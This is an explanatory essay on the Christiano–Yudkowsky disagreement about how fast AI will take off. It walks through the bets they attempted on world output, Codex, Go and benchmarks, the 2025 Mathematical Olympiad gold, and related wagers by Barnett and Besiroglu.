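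### The threshold, and the reply from investment

Christiano had written in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought this missed how feedback works, and compared it to a nuclear reactor. Neutrons in a reactor split atoms, which releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same, but after 10,000 generations the first reduces the neutrons to less than 0.005% of their original number, and the second multiplies them by about 22,000. Likewise, an AI that falls slightly short of sustaining its own improvement might achieve nothing dramatic, while a very similar one takes off.

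The analogy shows that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. How abrupt the effect is depends on the length of a generation. At a factor of 1.001, growth of 10% takes about 95 generations. Neutrons go through that many in a moment, but it would take decades if each generation were an AI system that needed several months to build. For Yudkowsky's conclusion to follow, AI systems must therefore also improve themselves in short cycles, or by large steps, soon after they become able to do so.

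A reader of the second transcript put the disagreement into an equation. Let *x* be the quality of AI, *h* the speed at which people improve it, and *r* the efficiency with which AI improves itself:

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + *rx*

AI improves almost linearly while *rx* is small and exponentially once *rx* is large. Its own contribution overtakes people's when *rx* = *h*. At that point, people are improving AI at a proportional rate of *h*/*x*, which equals *r*, so AI is improving itself only as fast as people are already improving it. Christiano replied that this was exactly his claim. If AI could improve itself much faster than people were improving it, he said, its contribution would have overtaken theirs earlier. To get Yudkowsky's result, *r* has to rise steeply at some level of ability, as he thinks it did for the ancestors of humans.

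Cotra restated this without the equation by asking how long a given AI system would take to turn itself into a superintelligence with no human help. For weak systems the answer is never. She suggested that Yudkowsky expects the answer to drop from "never" to a fairly short time, and that Christiano expects it to drop to a very long time and then keep shrinking. Christiano agreed that this difference was probably the main disagreement, and guessed that the time might halve every year. Both men accepted that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Christiano thought it would come years before, but Yudkowsky did not think that was clear.

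Christiano also argued that a newcomer can make a huge leap in a neglected field because nobody has made the easy improvements yet. DeepMind could do this in Go, where the best programs had come from individuals or tiny teams. It could not have done the same in an industry that had already invested trillions, because rivals would already have made every easy improvement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane also came out of a neglected field, but it needed years of improvement before it mattered, and by then aviation had become an industry. He accepted nuclear weapons as the most extreme real case of such a leap, but said that even the Manhattan Project took years, cost tens of billions of dollars and was run by a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

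Yudkowsky objected that this assumes everyone knows where to invest. He argued that inventors often succeed in areas close to, but outside, those attracting the most money. He pointed out that plenty of companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but no other team of DeepMind's size and computing power was trying to build AlphaGo. In his view, trillions could go into AI research and the fatal prototype could still come from an area nobody had explored. He added that he knew of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value.

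The examples on both sides were chosen after the fact, so they settle little. Christiano's argument has the advantage that he named conditions under which it would fail. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending $100 billion in all the years before. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

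### Bets on world output

The four-year doubling looked like the obvious bet because Yudkowsky flatly denied that it would happen first, but he could never publicly win such a bet. If the doubling happened, Christiano would win, and anyone could check the figures. If Yudkowsky was right, the world would end before the doubling, and until then each year of ordinary growth would fit both views.

The dates caused more trouble. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if AI began to transform everything in 2025, since a four-year doubling that started then could finish only if the world lasted until 2029. Christiano said that if something on the scale of a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to collect its energy) appeared in 2025, his prediction would have been wrong. If things merely felt crazy in 2025 and the world ended less than four years later, he said, they would have to define "crazy"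 very carefully. As examples he suggested enormous spending on AI research and a scramble for chips, which Yudkowsky thought his own model more or less ruled out.

Christiano then proposed a lower threshold of 10% GWP growth in a single year before doom. He thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be of much help. Yudkowsky did not want to lose because of a rebound from a year of no growth during the pandemic, and he wanted to check how much growth normally varies. He recalled a current rate of about 5%, while Christiano put it at 3% to 4%, with a recent high of 5.5% in 2006–07. Those details were easy to fix, but Yudkowsky also said that his model did not rule out 10% growth, although if it happened he would admit that it looked like the start of what Christiano had predicted.

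Both men saw the asymmetry. Christiano said they should write the bet down properly at some point, but first needed a way for Yudkowsky to get credit, since nothing could resolve in his favour until the end. They never found one. A prepaid bet like Caplan's would have solved part of the problem, because Christiano could have paid at once and Yudkowsky could have repaid him a larger sum after the first year of 10% growth. But neither man was short of money to bet with. They were arguing about whose way of thinking other people should trust, and a prepaid bet could not have given Yudkowsky that trust in advance.

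Yudkowsky asked whether any sign that his prediction was coming true would appear before the world ended. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human level, or that some ability might jump in a field where people had already invested heavily. They did not bet on either suggestion. Yudkowsky said there would be a tiny benefit if Christiano declared him right six months before the end, and Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

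### Codex, chatbots and Nvidia

OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code, which seemed to offer a test of their views within a few years. Christiano thought the first version was still not useful. He expected Codex's income to rise quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved rapidly within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

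Yudkowsky offered to take "literally anything else" against a specific forecast by Christiano. Christiano would not accept, because he would lose if Codex failed to make money, and he did not think failure less likely than Yudkowsky did. He wanted a threshold, with one of them betting above it and the other below. Yudkowsky then proposed to exclude stagnation from the bet, so that Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. He asked how they could measure that. Christiano said the test was unfair to Yudkowsky, because income depended on many programmers adopting the tool, and slow adoption could hide a jump in its ability. Yudkowsky said competition might hold down what any seller earned even if the tool had become far more useful, and they took the proposal no further.

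Two months later, in the comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano proposed a usable measure of smoothness. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow each year by a factor closer to two than to ten. More precisely, he predicted that most of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value less than tripled. Suppose the value rises a hundredfold, by a factor of 20 in one year and a factor of 5 over the remaining years. Christiano would be wrong, because that one year makes up about 65% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Anyone with reliable revenue figures could apply this test to translation, Codex or any other product.

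Yudkowsky answered that his model allowed for large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but that he was much less sure anyone could charge high prices for it. He asked whether Christiano expected the number of users to rise smoothly too. Christiano did, but said users were harder to define than revenue, and the two again could not agree on what to count.

They came closer to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been "pretty surprised" if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads. But he worried that self-driving cars might earn $10 billion in some restricted use that needed no better technology, and he thought Chinese chatbots might have passed $1 billion already. Neither man had looked into the market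 or gave a probability.

Nvidia's share price failed as a bet because Yudkowsky had no opinion on it. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI systems run, and Christiano believed that it sold them for around ten times their cost. He expected competitors such as Google to erode that margin, so that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, provided he named the other companies in advance. Christiano named TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, but then agreed that it was not very exposed to AI and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could ruin the comparison. He had made the same investment over the previous year and lost money, because Nvidia had risen 70% and his semiconductor shares only 50%.

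Christiano warned that if Yudkowsky made no counterprediction, he could not say afterwards that events had proved him right. The warning was reasonable, but without a counterprediction, Christiano's forecast tested him only against other investors, so even a clear result would have provided very little evidence about takeoff.

### Go, chess and the trends in benchmarks

AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a broken trend. Christiano thought he exaggerated the break and proposed looking at Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that the stronger one wins, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph for chess programs would jump a little for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then flatten, and then jump again for DeepMind's programs. But he had no strong view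 about the chess graph or about Go.

In the second conversation, Christiano went through the figures for Go. Programs had gained about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained one of those stones, so it was close to the trend. Its successors went much further. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind had ended up five or six years ahead of schedule, then redid the calculation in Elo. The strongest version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and letting a program play against itself tends to inflate its rating, but he settled on about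 ten years.

Christiano acknowledged that this doubled the break he had started with. He did not count it against his view, because hardly anyone had been working on Go before DeepMind. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a unit that made the history look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. They could not bet on this dispute, because it was about past results that both sides already knew.

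Yudkowsky tried to turn the example into a forecast by predicting that the time between an AI first becoming competent at a narrow task and surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was delighted and suggested testing this in coding, mathematics or robotics. They could measure how long AI took to get from the level of an engineer paid $50,000 a year to one paid $500,000, or from a median high-school student to a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Christiano too expected these gaps to be shorter than those in chess and Go, lasting years instead of decades. Yudkowsky feared that somebody would collect the historical data, both of them would extrapolate the same trend from it, and each would then claim that the result supported his view.

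Yudkowsky had a similar worry about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. Cotra suggested betting on whether scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise faster than Christiano expected, and then suggested a group of six benchmarks in case a single one was too noisy. Yudkowsky would not bet until he knew that Christiano's method differed from his own. Both admired superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and both extrapolated a trend whenever they had one. Christiano and colleagues kept returning to this overlap as an obstacle to a bet. Christiano said he expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky did not think learning to do the same was a good use of his time.

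Yudkowsky preferred to bet that something in a large collection would break its trend, because he could not have said in 2015 that Go in particular would. He compared this to buying options that pay out when the stock market moves sharply, and the three of them then spent several minutes trying to work out what the comparison implied about Christiano's prices. Christiano said they had a bet if Yudkowsky could supply any way of counting upward breaks. Yudkowsky supplied none, and said he might not accept one even if Christiano offered it.

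That was a missed opportunity, because a small set of predictions would have been enough to shift a fair-minded observer's view before the question of doom was settled. In the November comments Christiano imagined five surprising events, each with a 20% chance on Yudkowsky's view and 5% on his own. If the events are independent and none of them happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour, which is slightly more than one bit of evidence. If exactly one happens, the ratio is about 2 in Yudkowsky's favour.

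Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for signs of sudden change in scaling curves, which show how a model's errors fall as developers make it larger or train it longer. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a "core" that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lacked. Christiano asked whether the curves would look different when a system reached that core. Yudkowsky asked whether the curves had jumped with the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano thought they had not, but he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said his view would still hold if the fatal system showed no big jump on existing tests and improved quickly at tasks few people had paid attention to. This may be true, but it meant that a smooth curve could not count as evidence against his view.

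They also tried to bet on what it would take to remove GPT-3's air of not understanding what was going on. Christiano expected that more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. Yudkowsky predicted at least one large change of design. Christiano listed possible changes, and Yudkowsky called some large and some small. By that standard, researchers were already making large changes more than once a year, so Yudkowsky's prediction was almost certain to come true whichever of them was right. Yudkowsky also refused to discuss particular ideas that he thought might work, because he did not want anyone to build them. Christiano suggested asking instead whether new models would do much better than the old scaling curves implied. That was probably the best version of the question, but Yudkowsky was running out of energy, and the conversation ended a few minutes later.

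In the comments on that conversation, Christiano described a possible outcome that would have distinguished their views more sharply. He gave roughly a 10% chance that within five years, using known methods and more computing power, developers would have a system that was clearly on course to improve itself to superintelligence but would take a very long time to get there. He pictured it proposing changes to itself with the judgement of a rather dim child. He believed Yudkowsky would call this unlikely unless somebody first added a missing ingredient. Such a slow self-improver would fit Christiano's model but not the reactor analogy. Nobody proposed a test for it, and two people could easily disagree about whether a given system was "on course".

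### Signs of one world or the other

Yudkowsky often could not tell what Christiano's view ruled out, as he had complained in their first conversation, so he asked for things that should not happen before the four-year doubling. Suppose an AI helped to design a chip, and researchers who used the chip finished their papers in half the time. Christiano said this would count as AI doubling the speed of research only if the whole field was achieving twice as much. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, slowed everything down. Christiano answered that if they always did, the doubling would never come and he would have been wrong.

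Towards the end of the second conversation, Yudkowsky suggested giving up on neatly resolvable bets. He proposed that they each describe the next few years, so that somebody could look back later and judge who had sounded right. A prediction that both men endorsed would count for neither. This produced a list of observations, which they sorted into the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

| Observation | Whose view it favours | What they said about it |
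|---|---|---|
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion and heads towards $10 trillion | Christiano's | Weak evidence at first; perhaps 20 to 1 by $10 trillion, according to Yudkowsky |
| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels | Christiano's | Christiano expected this, but not before the four-year doubling |
| The AI industry grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | Yudkowsky did not predict it, but his model allows it and Christiano's does not |
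| AI looks able to do far more than it actually does in the economy | Yudkowsky's | Christiano said it would need a lot of work to define |
| Performance suddenly improves much faster with model size | Yudkowsky's | Yudkowsky would not name a benchmark |
| AI passes a rigorous Turing test with little economic effect | Neither | Neither man expected this |

Christiano and Yudkowsky hid some of the numbers on spending behind spoiler tags to keep their guesses independent, but this only partly worked. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano had in mind $10 trillion or something equally shocking. Christiano read that guess before estimating that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion, though he said he often thought about figures of that size. His ratio of 20 to 1 equals about 4.3 bits, more than anything else they discussed,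 and he offered it against himself.

Most of the observations tied to a number or a clear event could only help Christiano. Yudkowsky said that the factory, for example, could show that Christiano was right but not that he himself was. The signs that favoured Yudkowsky were vaguer, and Christiano or Cotra had suggested most of them. This was partly bad luck. His theory is mainly about what happens after a threshold, and he said he did not know much about the time before it. Cotra pointed out that he had already bet Caplan that the world would end by 2030, and asked whether he really had no disagreements with ordinary forecasters about the years before then. Yudkowsky answered that such disagreements were hard to find much before the final phase.

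### The quarrel over AlphaGo and credit

The argument had started with Yudkowsky's claim that the recent past supported his view. In his commentary on the essay, he had written that people persuaded by it were the same sort of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano found this condescending and asked what Yudkowsky had predicted. He said he could accept that they disagreed on a central question but made the same forecasts. In that case, though, he thought Yudkowsky should not claim credit for good predictions or blame the other side for bad ones.

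His point follows from how likelihood ratios work. To give anyone credit for AlphaGo, an observer would need to know the probability each man gave it beforehand, and neither had published one. Yudkowsky's position was especially weak because he had lost money betting against AlphaGo. He told Christiano that events had turned out even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". So AlphaGo may count against Hanson, who had expected smoother progress, but Yudkowsky did not successfully forecast it.

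It is also unclear how surprising AlphaGo was. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving it a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader found that two public forecasting sites had both put the chance at about 65% shortly before the match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone who used the sites, and gave one example. By the time of these forecasts, AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, so the match against Lee was no longer the main surprise. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that at the current rate of progress programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took them two years. This and Christiano's own Elo calculation support Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo broke a trend, but they do not show that gradualists must be surprised by such breaks in neglected fields.

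Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo publicly, which he said would have been the impressive feat. Christiano said he would have to search his old comments. In November Yudkowsky returned to the point, saying that Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, deserved some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because he had said in advance that making language models larger would work. Yudkowsky said Christiano could earn the same kind of credit by publishing his own view of the next five years, without anyone betting against him.

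Christiano answered that his predictions were boring. He thought crazy things happened rarely, while Yudkowsky thought they happened often, so Christiano's forecasts would mostly be that trends would continue. If two out of twenty failed, nobody could judge that result without Yudkowsky's numbers for comparison. Christiano was right that comparing the two men required forecasts from both, though Yudkowsky was also right that a published forecast can show whether its author is well calibrated. Christiano listed subjects on which he expected to do better than Yudkowsky, including how often trends break, where AI companies' profits would come from, how fast spending would rise and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals.

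Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that gradualists choose their smooth curve after the fact. He said somebody will always find a measure that rose steadily, and could do so even after the world ended. Christiano replied that this should make betting easier. If it was hard to know in advance which measures would stay smooth, he could list some, and Yudkowsky should give each one a lower chance of staying smooth than Christiano did.

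In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of how well language models predict the next word in a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two, and Barnett suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that OpenAI had barely announced the paper and that the score had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. In Branwen's view, it mattered because simply making models larger had kept working when almost everyone expected it to stop. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was part of why he found it hard to bet with Christiano. He said gradualists could predict the smooth score, but he cared about when new abilities would appear, and no one knew how to predict that from the graph.

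Barnett then asked Yudkowsky to name an ability that would appear suddenly and propose a bet. Christiano had already said that he would predict jobs, income or performance on any test, and that Yudkowsky could suggest another measure if he thought those were wrong. Yudkowsky had a point, since a smooth average can hide the moment when a particular ability becomes useful. But people can also define and date that moment, for instance by asking when an AI will first solve problems of a given difficulty.

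Christiano admitted that betting might be a poor use of their time and that, if so, he had been wrong to claim the "epistemic high ground" for his willingness to bet. He had wanted a neat way to show that Yudkowsky was wrong, partly because the commentary had annoyed him. When the discussion later turned to programs that prove theorems, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano said he would be surprised, and this time both gave numbers.

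## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and other bets on milestones

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, wrote before that year's contest that roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. In seven of the previous ten years, a gold medal required full marks on five problems, and in the other three it required full marks on four.

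Yudkowsky's number referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. He said "at least 16%", then noticed that the organisers wanted the AI to be open-source before the first day of the contest. He thought a silly condition like that could make a correct forecast count as wrong, so he restated his claim: there was a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

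Christiano first guessed that gold was well over five years away and gave it less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then looked at past problems and medal thresholds, and within a week he had raised his estimate to 8%. He later called his first guess a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field (he had been at the 2008 contest, according to one reader). No AI result had prompted the change, so he argued that it had little to do with forecasting AI. But he suspected that he had kept the final number too low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first guess.

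He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which was closer to what he actually believed about machines. He set a rule for identifying that problem so that nobody could pick it in hindsight. It would be number 6 by default, but number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangement) and number 6 was algebra.

Gold is a noisier target because it depends on which problems are set. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that a program can turn most geometry problems into algebra and solve them by calculation. The reader thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. Christiano found this plausible. He said that an AI with four contests to try was fairly likely to get one set of problems that suited it,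 and that he had raised his probability for gold accordingly.

Many onlookers thought an AI gold was more likely than either man did. One early trader on Manifold pushed the market's probability down from 58% to 40%, still far above Yudkowsky's 16%, and another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would also go higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. The higher estimates also limit how much the result supports Yudkowsky's theory, since they came from people who did not share it.

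### Before the contest, or by the end of the year

The two forecasts were about slightly different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had meant a capability that existed by the end of the year. Christiano used his own wording for both forecasts when he wrote up the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%, and he urged Yudkowsky to state a higher one if he wanted more credit should an AI win gold. Yudkowsky did not raise the number or correct the wording.

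The difference matters because an AI trained after the contest may have seen the answers. It came up on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market that would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In 2024 somebody changed the market's title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" for clarity, which moved it closer to Yudkowsky's version. Traders then argued whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems months after the contest. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

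Before that contest he posted detailed rules on the same market:

- The AI needs full marks on enough problems for gold, with no partial credit.
- It may write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it must choose one final proof for each problem.
- It gets four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- The software, the computers and the settings must all exist before the contest. A company may not run a hundred systems and report the best one.
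- A company may grade its own answers, as long as the grading looks defensible.

Christiano also said he would have gone up to 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of December. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event." With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky only about 0.7 bits instead of one.

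### How little one such bet can show

A gold was worth one bit of epistemic credit to Yudkowsky, and a result short of gold was worth log₂(92/84), or about 0.131 bits, to Christiano. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the amount anyone could expect to learn before the result was known.

Suppose first that Yudkowsky's 16% was the correct probability. His expected gain was then

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits.

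If Christiano's 8% was correct, his own expected gain was

0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits.

So it would take 20 to 25 independent bets like this to produce one expected bit of information. The bet could be expected to provide little information because both men thought the event unlikely and gave similar probabilities. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, as one reader did, the expected information would have been five to six times larger. A question on which one person said 80% and the other 20% would provide 1.2 expected bits, as much as 24 to 30 Olympiad bets.

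Even a full bit of evidence may be too much. A reader suggested that a gold medal should raise Yudkowsky's weight by a factor of only about 1.05, and Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, whereas people wanted to compare their models of AI.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024, a year early. Luong and Lockhart (2025) recount in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems that year and scored 28 points, a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Christiano had given bronze or silver about a 20% chance and said in advance that neither would earn Yudkowsky any credit.

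Christiano's rule about the hardest problem mattered that year. AlphaProof solved number 6, which almost no human contestant managed, but failed on number 3. Only number 3 counted under the rule, because it was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. Excluding number 6 was close to what Christiano had intended. Epoch AI describes its solution as a long, tedious analysis of cases that no human would want to write, while number 3 could not be solved that way.

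The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems for 35 points. It had worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former medallists marked each proof independently and settled the scores once they all agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted on the 19th that nobody outside the company had confirmed the result.

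Google DeepMind announced on the 21st that an advanced version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 points, with five complete solutions written in ordinary language within the time limit. The contest's coordinators had marked its answers by the same criteria as the students', and the contest's president confirmed the score. Luong and Lockhart add that this review covered only the answers, not the system that produced them. They also say DeepMind had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. Christiano's rules did not forbid this help.

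Both models solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on number 6, a combinatorics problem. Each scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Number 6 counted as the hardest problem that year, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. He gained nothing from this forecast, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability to compare it with. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bits.

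A reader of Christiano's 2022 post linked to OpenAI's announcement and judged that it did not count yet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment there, the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". This confirmation is second-hand, but it fits the rules Christiano had published. He had promised to give any company that announced its result within a week of the contest the benefit of the doubt about whether it had adjusted its system after seeing the problems, and both companies met that deadline. Outsiders have only the companies' word that they made no such adjustments. The dispute over "the end of 2025" did not need to be settled, because the gold satisfied both versions.

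### The updates Christiano had announced

Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, so he meant to treat the gold as about one bit of evidence on each question.

Someone who plans to raise his estimate after one result must also plan to lower it after the other, or his current estimate is wrong. If he gave gold an 8% chance and would have raised his estimate from 25% to 40% after it, his estimate after four contests without gold should have been (25 − 0.08 × 40)/0.92, or about 24%. For hard takeoff it should have been about 28%. Four years without gold would barely have changed his estimates, because he already expected that result.

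He also said that the updates would be smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so the 40% and 50% figures overstate the updates he had committed to. He had probably made part of the update already, since he wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He doesn't appear to have published revised numbers since, and Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have said what he thinks the win established.

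Christiano had explained why he expected to learn little about the main dispute from the bet. It tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so their theories of intelligence did not make different predictions there. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, and he had never claimed that progress is smooth in neglected areas. Theorem proving also earns very little money, so the result could not show whether huge investment will come before the most dangerous systems do.

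Yudkowsky had his own complaint about the Olympiad question, which they chose only after questions closer to their dispute had failed. He stressed that he had first named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his, including the four-year doubling of GWP, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect programmers ever to earn that much, and expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the main danger. He thought they should bet on milder versions, such as a $1 billion training run, because views like theirs are usually "modestly undermined" and seldom falsified.

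The details of the 2025 contest weaken the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the models solved and 50 to the sixth. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest by May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before, so the gold required little that AI systems had not already done. Epoch AI sees the real advance in reliability, since each model submitted one proof per problem and made no logical slip in five of them, even though no computer could check this kind of work automatically.

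A milestone can mean less than expected if the contest's problems happen to be easy. Just before the Olympiad, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a truly creative proof or solve number 3 or number 6, which are normally the hardest problems of each day. Models then solved number 3, but it was easier than usual and the obvious approach was enough.

Christiano had also worried about a lucky year. He thought gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem prover in a year when four problems were enough, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He was wrong about which kind of system would win gold, but the results of that contest did not contradict his doubt about combinatorics.

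Both sides can find support in how the gold was won. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a team of three at OpenAI started the project only a few months before the contest. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said the result surprised many researchers inside the company. This fits what Christiano had said he would conclude from a gold, that progress depends more on where people choose to put their effort than on gradual increases in model size.

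But Wei described steady progress. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he ranks mathematics tests by how long a top human needs for one problem: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school questions, 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 for a harder American contest and 100 for the Olympiad. Each time is ten times longer than the last, which looks like a trend a gradualist could have extrapolated. Yudkowsky could fairly ask whether anyone had done so before July 2025.

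### An offer to people who expected AI soon

A few weeks after Christiano's post, another writer gave a more than 30% chance that AI systems were three to seven years from extremely dangerous abilities, and called on the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied in April 2022 by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a given date:

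- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins Olympiad gold, by Christiano's criteria.
- A company uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion worth of hardware, to train one model.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably at close to human speed.
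- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds on the bet with a deadline at the start of 2026. On the bet with a deadline at the start of 2030, the other side had to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, so it was worth taking only for someone more than 75% sure that at least two of the events would happen. Critics objected that someone who put the danger at 30% had no reason to take that bet. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that the milestones fell far short of general AI and so should be much more likely to be reached.

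Readers also disputed whether the milestones had much to do with danger. Barnett and Besiroglu said they would be baffled if general AI could be imminent while robots still could not wash dishes. One critic replied that an AI might rule every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. The writer who had raised the original alarm, and had since retracted it, said that an AI that writes excellent software would not need good driving skills or manual dexterity to take over.

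Two people took the offer. One accepted the 2030 terms, with $1,500 against $500, and the alarm's author accepted the 2026 version at even odds. By November 2022, Barnett had decided that he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu followed in December. One of them later wrote that the offer was bad even for someone who expected AI to take decades, because anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that their predictions were poor. Traders on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a Manifold market on the 2030 version, gave the pair a 1.9% chance of winning.

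This was a clearer defeat than Christiano's, since they had forecast at even odds and conceded less than halfway to the deadline. But they lost on only one claim, that powerful AI is not coming soon. Barnett had said as much when he made the offer. He saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and transforming the economy, and pointed out that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, each time prompting people to invent a harder one.

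### Caplan's bets with Barnett and Karnofsky

Barnett took the optimistic side on AI's abilities in his bet with Caplan about the economics exams, which runs until early 2029. After GPT-4's top mark, Caplan looked likely to lose, and by 2024 traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning. They gave Barnett a 23% chance in a second bet with Caplan, on whether economic growth will become explosive by 2043. Traders were much more confident in Barnett's first bet than in his second, which matches his own distinction between passing tests and changing the economy.

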